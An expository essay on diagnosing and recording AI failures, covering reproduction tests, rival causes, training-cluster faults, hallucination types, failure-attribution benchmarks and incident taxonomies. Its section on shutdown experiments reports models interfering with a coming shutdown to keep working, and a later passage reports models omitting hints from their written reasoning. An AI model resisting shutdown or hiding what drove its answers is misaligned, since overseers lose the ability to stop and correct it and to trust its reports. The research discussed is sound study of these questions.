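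An investigator begins by trying to reproduce the failure with the same model version, settings and input. One attempt is rarely enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the wrong answer appears in 5% of runs, the chance of missing it in n runs is 0.95ⁿ, so the investigator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These runs also provide a failure rate to compare with later rates.

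Next, the investigator lists the causes that could produce the symptom, including the dull ones. She can use old records to order the list by P(cause | symptom), which is how often each cause was responsible when the symptom appeared. A rare cause should stay on the list until evidence rules it out.

Then she looks for evidence that distinguishes the five possible causes. A record of what the model wrote, before the website displayed anything, separates the cache from the other four causes, and a log of the model's input distinguishes most of those four from one another. The assistant's confident tone doesn't help, because it is compatible with all five. It makes sense to start with a check that is easy and rules out the most causes.

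A log can show that the August page was in the input, but not that the page caused the failure. To test whether it did, she replays the recorded input with only that page replaced, enough times to compare the failure rate with that of the original input.

Last, the investigator applies the fix and checks whether the failure returns. If the failure rate is 5%, twenty correct answers in a row would occur 36% of the time even without a fix. As a rule of thumb, after n runs with no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.3% after a thousand runs.

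| Step | Access needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | The product, for a rough attempt; the full input, settings and model version, for an exact one | Users for the first, the operator for the second |
| List rival causes | A description of the system's parts | The operator, with help from the model's supplier |
| Find an observation on which they differ | Logs; for causes inside the model, its weights | The operator for logs; the supplier for weights, or anyone if the weights are public |
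| Change one factor | Control of that factor, whether it is a prompt, a document, the weights or the training data | The operator for prompts and documents; the supplier for weights and training data |
| Apply the fix and watch | Control of the faulty part, and records of live use | Whoever runs that part |

A customer that rents its model, such as a retailer, can test the prompt, the documents and its own software, but little else. If all of those pass, it can only conclude that the cause is probably somewhere in the model.

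When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine a failure more closely. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* finds the first token, or piece of a word, where a model's output goes wrong, then traces which parts of the input and the model favoured that token over a better one. Researchers still analyse the results by hand, so the method is hardly a routine check for every complaint.

### Symptoms in training clusters

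Engineers who run the large computer clusters used to train AI models can start from a ready-made list of rival causes. An early example comes from Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, who studied eleven months of jobs on two clusters at Meta. The clusters had about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. Their table maps each symptom to three "failure domains" in which its cause might lie. These are eight of its twelve rows, in plainer words:

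| Symptom | User's program | System software | Hardware | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of memory | Yes | No | No | Bug in the user's program |
| GPU unavailable | No | Yes | Yes | Connection error, driver problem, heat |
| GPU memory errors | No | No | Yes | Heat, cosmic rays, defective or worn memory |
| GPU driver or firmware error | No | Yes | No | Outdated software, high load |
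| Error on a fast network link | No | No | Yes | Electrical or material failure, faulty switch |
| Storage can't be reached | No | Yes | No | Network failure, stuck driver, storage fault |
| Communication between GPUs times out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Crash in the user's program, deadlock, failed hardware |
| System services fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interference from the user's program, software bugs, a split network |

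GPUs that share a job have to exchange results regularly, and the software reports a timeout when an exchange hasn't finished within several minutes. The network may have failed, or another GPU may never have started the exchange because it was still waiting for data. In the second case, the GPU that reported the timeout is working properly. Kokolis and colleagues warn that people tend to blame the nearest component. They recommend differential diagnosis, the medical practice of ruling out possible causes until only a few remain.

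The cause of a failure is easier to find when engineers have several checks on the same component. On the larger cluster, 57% of failures in the connection between a GPU and its server came without the matching error code from the GPU, so an engineer who relied on that code alone would have missed them.

Restarting a failed job on another machine is a simple way to change one factor. If the job fails there too, a bug in the user's program becomes more likely. The clusters restart jobs automatically after a failed hardware check, mainly to save time.

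In their statistics, Kokolis and colleagues attribute a failed job to a cause if a check detected that cause in the job's last ten minutes or the five minutes after it. This is a reasonable way to decide which machine to take out of service, but it shows only that a check detected a problem around the time the job failed, not that the problem caused the failure.

### Models that kept working when told to allow shutdown

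Rival causes are harder to separate when one of them is a motive. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some models, partway through a series of maths problems, interfered with a coming shutdown and kept working, sometimes even when they had been instructed to allow it. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. A more mundane explanation was that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had not been told which took priority.

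Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, looked for conditions in which the two explanations predict different results. If a model resists because it wants to survive, clearer instructions shouldn't matter much, and a greater threat should make the resistance worse. If the instructions are the problem, ranking them should end it. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

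| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if it receives a shutdown message | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so a model counted as resisting if it first tried to save its answers. Palisade counted only actual interference. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs per condition.

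The last two rows are the most persuasive. The threat of replacement had no visible effect, and neither did shutdown once it no longer kept the model from finishing its task. The third row is slightly harder to interpret because the clarified instructions both ranked shutdown first and specified which action would count as complying, since the model had sometimes simply stopped acting. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that second change.

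A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supports the same conclusion. It used Palisade's code and measure to test o4-mini, with 100 runs in each condition. Resistance fell from about 15% to zero with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 runs with no resistance.

A Palisade researcher replied that the two groups mostly agreed. Palisade had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and it also thought the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task. But in its own tests, giving shutdown precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model. The researcher added that there are so many possible prompts that someone who searches hard enough can probably find one that removes or produces almost any behaviour. The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly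 on how hard the researchers had to search, and Palisade said it had found the behaviour on about its second attempt.

Others objected that "ambiguous instructions" is an incomplete explanation. A model that is switched off can't finish its task, so almost any task gives it some reason to avoid shutdown. A clear instruction may outweigh that reason without removing it, and in a longer or more important task, the reason might outweigh the instruction. Nanda accepted that a model may reason this way about the task in hand, but saw an important difference between a goal that comes from the prompt and one the model carries from task to task. Developers can change the first by rewriting the prompt.

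I would put the task and the unclear ranking down as joint causes, since removing either one ended the behaviour in these tests.

The record should also describe the evidence as experimental and limited to a few models in one environment. The evidence does not rule out a weak preference for survival, because the set-up is too sensitive to wording to detect one.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a wider warning about studies of this kind by comparing research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan, without asking how often such signs would occur by chance. When Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly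 prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to state a null hypothesis (the mundane explanation that a result has to rule out) and to include control conditions that test it. For shutdown tests, they suggest giving the model an equally contradictory but harmless pair of instructions. If a model wavers when told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, then wavering over shutdown may show only how models handle contradictions. They don't claim that scheming is impossible. A harmless control would also improve the Google DeepMind tests by showing whether models treat shutdown differently from any other interruption.

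### Hallucination divided by cause

Engineers can use the same approach to distinguish between causes of the same symptom. A model may give a false answer because it lacks the correct answer, or because it has that answer but fails to use it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that separates these two causes.

In one study, researchers asked three open-weight models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, trivia questions with known answers. Each model answered every question six times under a neutral prompt. If all six answers were wrong, the researchers classified the model as lacking the knowledge to answer that question. If all six were right, they asked again under a changed prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. They set aside questions that the model answered correctly one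 to five times.

The mildest of the changed prompts asked for factual and precise answers, and the most misleading began with several false answers to other questions. Under these prompts, the models wrongly answered 4% to 24% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. One model correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the neutral prompt, but placed it in the Pacific when asked to be factual.

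Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be accurate regardless of any problems in the text. The instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors caused by missing knowledge. An engineer who knows which kind of error she has can therefore decide whether to change the prompt or give the model a source to consult.

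Part of this contrast comes from how the questions were selected, though. One group contains only questions that the model had failed six times out of six, so rewording them was unlikely to produce many correct answers. The test also measures only what a model outputs, and a model may encode an answer that it doesn't produce in six attempts. Investigators with access to the weights can sometimes detect such answers. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal states and found cases where a model internally ranked the right answer first but didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

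The lamp answer shows that two groups aren't enough, because a model that learned the sixty-day rule does have knowledge, but its knowledge is out of date. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) builds on an earlier division of hallucinations into factual gaps, outdated knowledge and reasoning failures. It adds a test of whether a model invents a value that is missing from a document it was just given. An assistant that answers from company documents could easily fail in this way, and more knowledge in its weights wouldn't help.

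*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines why a model that lacks an answer gives one anyway. Part of the explanation is that some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

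The rest of their explanation concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance p of being right then expects p points from a guess and nothing from admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from a guess becomes

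p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

This explanation is compatible with Simhi and colleagues' division, because missing knowledge and a habit of guessing can both cause the same false answer. Either a source or permission to say "I don't know" could have prevented it. The scoring explanation fits errors despite knowledge less well, because the model had a right answer available. To test the explanation on a particular model, a developer would have to train two copies that differ only in how the scoring treats "I don't know". The retailer can't do that, but its system prompt creates the same pressure by demanding a definite answer, and the retailer can test the effect by removing that demand.

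### How well software can find the cause

Reading transcripts takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, three experts named the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Labeling the runs took them about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

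The best method named the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of runs. A different method found the responsible step in 14.2% of runs, compared with about 12% for choosing at random. *TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 148 annotated runs containing 841 errors. The best model scored 11% on it when it had to give both the location and the type of each error.

Results in 2026 are much better, but they depend heavily on the test. Who&When Pro contains runs in which researchers deliberately inserted an error, while TraceElephant (Chen, Wang et al., *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) contains failures that occurred naturally. *FALAT* (2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) trace how information passes from step to step. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li et al., 2026) trains a small program to rank the steps by their wording.

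| Work | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, shorter runs | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, longer runs | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro | not given here | 90.9% |
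| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | not tested | 27.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Newer models account for much of the progress on Who&When. When Deng and colleagues ran the three original methods with 2026 models, the best method found the right step in 31.5% to 37.5% of runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply prompted current models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the shorter runs and Opus 4.8 in 39% of the longer ones, though the percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs.

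A method can score high on inserted errors without understanding the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, inserting the error also removed the agent's written reasoning from every later step. There, picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. A step's position can also be a clue in natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reran one of the original Who&When methods with a seven-billion-parameter model and found that the method did no better than guessing from a step's position.

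The drop from 91% to 27% in Duan and colleagues' results also has other causes. The TraceElephant runs average 27 steps, while the Who&When Pro runs average about six. There were also only 218 natural failures to learn from, compared with 6,257. Even so, anyone buying such a tool should ask for its score on natural failures about as long as their own.

Finding the step where a run went wrong doesn't explain the error. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80% of the Who&When Pro runs but identified the right type of error in only 41%. An engineer who knows the step but not the type of error could still choose the wrong fix.

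Models identify the cause of a failure more accurately when they have more information about the system. Chen and colleagues gave a model either the agents' outputs alone or the full record, including what each agent had received and how the system was set up. With the full record, step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, and agent accuracy from 54% to 66%. Letting the software rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%. They also judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone, so some of the benchmark's reference answers are doubtful.

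The two benchmarks sometimes assign the same failure to different steps. For example, one agent might invent a fact and a fact-checking agent might let it through. Under Who&When's rule, the invention is at fault because it was the earliest mistake. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then. This is the stopping problem again, and a tool trained on one rule will look inaccurate when tested on the other. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the judgements of several annotators instead of choosing a single answer.

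Zheng and colleagues think models may encode more information about the cause of a failure than appears in their answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of seven small open models. On the shorter Who&When runs, the probes found the right step 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for the best prompt for each model. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But only the probes were trained on labelled failures from this benchmark, so some of the gap may reflect patterns in the benchmark, such as where errors tend to occur.

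For now, these tools are best used to shortlist the steps that may have caused a failure. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled error in 72% of the Who&When runs, which spares an engineer much of the reading before she replays the run with one suspected step corrected. Totals over many runs are also more reliable than results for single runs. In Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, though they were wrong about many individual cases.

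### Where diagnosis runs out

Changing one factor at a time can miss both causes of a failure when either is enough to produce it. For example, if a stale page contains an old rule that is also in the model's weights, correcting only one of them leaves the other to produce the same error. The engineer has to test all four combinations: both faults present, each one alone, and neither. Ten suspected factors would give 1,024 combinations, so in practice she can test only the pairs she has reason to suspect.

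The idea of a decisive error has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that once someone corrects a mistake, the later steps go right. An early mistake can then count as the cause of a failure that a second, independent mistake would have caused anyway.

Fixes for failures that don't repeat reliably are also hard to confirm. These failures can disappear without any repair, as in Luan and colleagues' reruns, so one clean rerun is weak evidence that a fix worked. Engineers can instead compare failure rates with and without the fix, but they need nearly 600 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2%. Kokolis and colleagues handle temporary hardware errors in a similar way, by watching for patterns across the whole cluster. If a supplier has replaced the model since the failure, people outside the supplier may be unable to rerun the original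 model.

A model's explanation of its behaviour may not reflect what produced that behaviour, whether the model wrote it before answering or gave it when asked afterwards. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned them in their written reasoning in only 20% to 30% of those cases. Summerfield and colleagues add that it is unclear how often we should expect a mention, so the omissions don't prove an intention to hide anything.

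Written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses. Rajamanoharan and Nanda noticed in Gemini's reasoning that the model kept returning to its unfinished task, and tested this by changing the instructions. If the retailer's engineer asks the assistant why it said sixty days, it may well reply that it relied on the current returns policy. It could give that reply whether its input contained the August page, the September page or no page, so she has to check the log.

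## Recording failures whose cause is unknown

Most people who keep lists of AI failures can't check the systems' logs. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies mainly on news reports, legal claims and other public documents. These rarely describe how a system works internally, so the database's editors usually have to record a failure without knowing its cause.

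### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed that experts infer the likely causes and mark them as inferences. Their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy starts with the system's purpose, which incident reports nearly always make clear, then covers how the system was built and finally the technical fault behind the failure.

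Their worked example is a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". An annotator would proceed as follows:

1. Read the reports and record the goal, which is translation.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal. One is Google Translate's habit of pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. Use the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge to choose the methods. Here they are a neural network and "distributional learning", which roughly means learning from the patterns in which words occur.
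4. Look up earlier incidents again, this time including those that used the same methods.
5. Choose the failure causes, in this case "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential", attaches the passages that support it, and can add an explanation. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known cause as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the failure and a potential cause as one that "probably" did. Annotators can upgrade or downgrade a label later.

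In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". That figure covers goals, methods and failure causes, and it probably understates the uncertainty about causes. Incidents averaged 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, so if every goal was "known", about 61% of the method and cause labels were "potential".

The average of 3.78 causes is also hard to interpret. Some incidents have several causes. For example, Pittaras and McGregor mention a bias that nobody could diagnose because the model was opaque. But two "potential" causes might be rival explanations, only one of which is right. A record should state whether its causes are joint or rival, because otherwise anyone who adds up the labels will count both rival explanations.

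The two grades also don't let an annotator record a cause that is merely possible or one that an investigator has ruled out. If "limited training data" is missing from a record, a reader can't tell whether the annotator rejected it, never considered it, or thought it had a 30% chance of being the cause.

Annotation has progressed slowly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels by September 2024. In July 2026, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody had yet applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of its incidents. The time required probably doesn't fully explain the slow progress, since Pittaras and McGregor estimated three to five minutes per incident when suitable labels already exist, or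 up to about 60 hours for 750 incidents. Finding people with the expertise may be harder than finding the time.

The annotated incidents also don't resemble recent ones. Autonomous driving is the most common known goal, with 37 incidents, and no other has more than 24. MIT's *incident timeline* reports that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

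MIT has covered the whole database by using a language model to classify the incidents, but its causal categories are easier to apply. They record whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. None identifies a technical fault. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that every model tested agreed with two expert reviewers on these categories at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The test used only ten incidents. The reviewers also read the same public reports as the models, so agreement between them can show that a model classifies a report as an expert would, but not that the report has the cause right.

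### When a guess becomes evidence for the next guess

Looking up similar cases is sensible, and the retailer's engineer does this when she ranks possible causes by how often each was responsible before. But the method becomes unreliable when the earlier labels were guesses. Suppose an annotator guesses that limited training data caused one translation failure. The next annotator finds that label, thinks it plausible and reuses it. After ten incidents, the database appears to hold ten pieces of evidence for this cause, but all ten could come from a single guess.

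Suppose investigators have established the cause of ten failures, and it was A in six and B in four. Annotators then label 90 similar failures without any new evidence. If they always choose the likelier cause, A's share rises from 60% to 96%. If they instead label 60% of the new cases A, its share stays the same, but the evidence looks much stronger than it is. The 95% interval for A's share is about 31% to 83% based on six cases out of ten, but would be about 50% to 69% based on 60 out of 100.

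Public reports can also make different causes look alike. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two vehicle collisions that were triggered by different events on the road. Someone using a taxonomy without enough context might attribute both to the same technical cause, such as a shift in the data. An annotator who uses the first collision as a model for the second will find it harder to see the difference.

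GMF's supporting passages and explanations help later readers see what a label is based on, but two further rules would help more. Annotators should record their own view before they see labels from similar cases. They should also record whether each causal label is based on evidence about the case or on analogy with other cases, and only labels based on evidence about the case should count in calculations of how common a cause is.

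### How medicine records an unknown cause

Doctors often have to name and treat a disease before they know its cause, and they call such a disease "idiopathic." For some of these diseases, they must first rule out the known causes. Before diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, they have to exclude causes such as drug damage and exposure to certain dusts. Used this way, "idiopathic" is more informative than a blank cause field because it means that someone looked for a cause and found none.

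The psychiatric label "not otherwise specified" mixed poor fit with missing information, as "other" often does in a list of AI failures. DSM-5 replaced it with two labels. A clinician uses "other specified" when she gives the reason the patient doesn't meet the criteria for a named disorder, and "unspecified" when she doesn't, often because she lacks information. A list of AI failures could split "other" in the same way. It also needs a value for "no technical fault", because some incidents have a known cause that doesn't fit a taxonomy of technical faults. Paeth and colleagues point out that their database includes deepfakes made by people whose software worked exactly as intended.

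A placeholder label can also be useful for research. In the 1970s, doctors found that many patients who developed hepatitis after blood transfusions had neither hepatitis A nor hepatitis B, and they called the condition "non-A, non-B hepatitis". After researchers identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, they tested stored blood from these patients and found that most had been infected with it. They could correct the old diagnoses because somebody had kept the samples. For AI failures, the equivalent is to keep the model's full input, its settings and its version number.

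Drug safety has a finer scale for uncertain causes. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which collects reports of suspected side effects worldwide, use six grades for the link between a drug and an event. The last column adapts these grades to AI failures.

| Grade | For a drug | For an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, it eases when the patient stops the drug and, if doctors need that test, returns with a new dose | The failure stops when an engineer removes the suspected cause and returns when she restores it, and she has excluded the rivals |
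| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the event eases when the patient stops the drug | A log shows the suspected cause, and other explanations are unlikely |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event | The suspected cause could have been present, but so could others |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations | The failure is rare or absent in tests of the suspected cause alone |
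| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or assessors are examining new data | Someone has asked for the logs |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The operator has deleted the logs |

The last two grades indicate whether a case is worth revisiting, not how probable a cause is. An engineer can sometimes rule a cause out, so an AI version should also have a grade stronger than "unlikely" for those causes. M-CARE's evidence levels grade the kind of study behind a case report, while these grades apply to one suspected cause in one case.

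The WHO-UMC grades still depend on judgement, and two assessors may disagree about whether another explanation is "unlikely". A record should therefore give both the grade and the reason for it.

### Separate fields for the problem, the findings and the conclusion

A reporting form can prevent many premature guesses by having separate fields for different facts. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national and regional regulators, publishes separate lists of codes for the problem someone observed with a device, the type of investigation, its findings, and its conclusion. Other lists cover the patient's symptoms, the effect on the patient's health, and the part of the device involved.

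Suppose a nurse reports that an infusion pump delivered too little medicine. This is the device problem, which she can identify without opening the pump. An investigator later finds that the battery no longer holds its charge, which is a finding. Poor maintenance, a bad batch of batteries or a design that drains them too fast could each explain it, and the investigator's choice among these is the conclusion. If the hospital throws the pump away before anyone can examine it, the nurse's code is still valid and the investigator can enter "cause not established". A separate code is used when a conclusion isn't available yet.

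The same division works for the lamp answer. "Sixty days" is the problem, the August page in the model's input is a finding, and the rebuild job's handling of file names is the conclusion. If a form has only one field for all three, the last person to edit it will probably overwrite the first person's record of what they saw.

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a similar division for AI failures in clinics. Clinicians record the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, and any actual or possible harm. Investigators add the model version, the logs and the data sources if they can get them. If they can't, they record the gap as a limitation and, where it matters, as a weakness for the clinic to correct. This is a good rule because repeated entries of "no logs" point to a problem the clinic can fix.

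Their classification separates the trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. Two reviewers, whose initials match two of the four authors, agreed on all 20 labels in five illustrative cases. But the mechanism labels sometimes only restate the problem. In one case, an AI tool recommended an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, and the reviewers gave the mechanism as a failure to recognise the interaction. This doesn't explain why the model missed it, so "unknown" would have been more accurate.

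The form proposed by Sidhu and colleagues avoids some of this by asking reporters to describe observable behaviour and leave out causal explanations. Suspected causes go in a later section, where "unknown" is one of the choices. Reporters also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. These labels are useful in cases such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use and difficult to tell when the harm ended. The form doesn't offer these labels for each suspected cause, so a reporter who ticks both "data issue" and "model issue" can't show which she thinks is more likely.

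### The AIDS case definition before and after HIV

AIDS surveillance shows how a symptom definition can change once researchers discover the cause. In 1981, American doctors reported rare infections and cancers in young men with no obvious reason to have weak immune systems. Some people called the condition "gay-related immune deficiency", a name that included a guess about who could get it. Cases in people with haemophilia and others soon showed that the guess was wrong.

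In September 1982, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published a case definition of AIDS. A case was a disease at least moderately predictive of a defect in cell-mediated immunity, in a person with no known cause for reduced resistance to that disease. Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer, counted only in people under 60, because older people sometimes developed it anyway. Doctors could apply these criteria without a theory of the cause. This let the CDC count cases and look for what the patients had in common, which suggested that the cause spread through sex and blood.

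French researchers isolated HIV in 1983, and a blood test became available in 1985. That year the CDC revised its definition of AIDS to add several diseases that counted if the patient tested positive, and to exclude patients who tested negative. In 1987 it added more conditions, including severe weight loss and dementia linked to HIV. The definition came to depend more on the cause, but HIV infection alone was never enough to meet it, because many infected people were still well and the CDC wanted to track severe disease.

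The 1993 revision changed the count the most. It added three illnesses and, more importantly, included anyone with HIV whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had fallen below 200 per microlitre of blood. Reported cases among adults and adolescents rose from about 49,000 in 1992 to about 103,500 in 1993. This increase came from the wider definition and did not mean that the epidemic had doubled. About 54% of the 1993 cases qualified only through the new conditions, and the number that met the older definition was almost the same as the year before.

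The CDC could separate these effects because its records showed which condition had qualified each patient. If the records had contained only the word "AIDS", nobody could have applied the old definition to the new cases. An AI team that redefines "outdated policy given as current" should record which of the criteria each failure met, and count failures under both definitions for at least one reporting period.

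### What a count can show when causes are missing

Suppose a company has recorded 100 incidents and wants to know what share were caused mainly by model behaviour, rather than by faulty data, serving software or something else. Investigators have found the main cause of 40 incidents, and it was model behaviour in 10 of them. That is 25% of the incidents with a known cause, but the share among all 100 may be different.

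That figure ignores 60 incidents. If model behaviour caused none of them, the true share is 10 out of 100, or 10%. If it caused all of them, the share is 70 out of 100, or 70%. In general, with N incidents, k known to have a given cause and u with no known cause, the true share lies between

k/N and (k + u)/N

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to missing data. The distance between the bounds is u/N, the share of incidents with unknown causes, so collecting more incidents doesn't narrow the range if that share stays the same. A company with 1,000 incidents and 600 unknown causes would have the same gap of 60 percentage points.

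The 25% would be right if the 60 unexplained incidents had the same mix of causes as the 40 explained ones, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do. Some causes are easier to find than others. A stale page in a log takes minutes to spot, while false information stored in the weights may be impossible for anyone but the supplier to find. In that case 25% is probably too low. Investigators also spend more time on serious failures, which may have different causes from minor ones. Companies may be more willing to publish a cause that makes a supplier look bad than one that makes the company look careless. And if staff use "model behaviour" as a label for anything they can't explain, some of the 10 cases may be misclassified, and even 10% is not a safe lower bound.

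Decisions about what to publish also have a large effect on incident records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of events involving AI agents. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm, and most of the rest were demonstrations or vulnerability reports. When the researchers removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share involving real harm rose to 40%. They stress that neither figure estimates how often agents cause harm, because both depend on who chose to publish.

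Kumar and colleagues also calculated bounds of the kind described above. They were unsure of the causal role in 113 records, for instance whether the agent had acted or a person had acted on its output. Among the records they finally coded as agent action, 33% involved real harm. Leaving out the doubtful records changed this share only slightly, to 32%, but assigning them all to minimize or maximize the share gave a range of 27% to 42%. Publishing all three results lets readers decide how much to trust the coding.

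Kumar and colleagues also record a detail as "unknown" rather than "no" when a source omits it. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not describe how safeguards had performed, so the team left that field out of its statistical analysis. Counting those records as cases with no safeguard would have produced an alarming and baseless statistic.

The company can narrow its own range of 10% to 70% in three ways:

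- Rule out causes one at a time. If logs show that model behaviour did not cause 20 of the unexplained incidents, the upper bound falls to 50%, even though nobody knows what did cause them.
- State an assumption and show its effect. If model behaviour is between half and twice as common among the unexplained incidents as among the explained ones, the overall share is between 17.5% and 40%.
- Investigate a random sample. Suppose the company picks 20 of the 60 by lot, finds the cause of every one, and model behaviour accounts for 10. The best estimate for all 100 incidents is then 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 52%.

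The random sample takes the most resources, but it is the only one of the three that directly addresses how investigators choose their cases. It works only if they don't drop the difficult ones.

### The lamp record before and after investigation

A multi-axis record has separate fields for symptom, cause, harm and certainty, so that none is used as a substitute for another. Here is one for the invented lamp case. The customer bought the lamp on 20 September and asked the assistant about returns on 14 October. She tried to return it on 4 November, but the retailer refused it, and she complained the next day.

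| Field | 5 November, before investigation | 20 November, after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One output, 14 October | Unchanged |
| Symptom | Outdated policy given as current: the answer was sixty days, the limit was thirty | Unchanged |
| Harm | Customer has lost the price of the lamp | Retailer refunded her after 16 days |
| Evidence | Transcript, receipt, dated copies of both policies | Also logs of the model's input and output, replays, the rebuild job's code |
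| Findings | Awaiting logs | Input contained the August page, with no warning on it |
| Cause: stale index | Possible | Certain: the rebuild job skips file names with spaces |
| Cause: no alarm for skipped files | Not yet considered | Probable, jointly with the above |
| Cause: lost message | Possible | Ruled out: the input contained her first message |
| Cause: false rule in the weights | Possible | Unlikely: no wrong answers in 200 replays with the September page |
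| Cause: pushy system prompt | Possible | Unlikely: 193 of 200 replays without the instruction were still wrong |
| Cause: old answer in the website's cache | Possible | Ruled out: the model's logged output matches the transcript |
| Mechanism | Unknown | The job skipped "Returns September", the index kept the August page, and the model relied on it |

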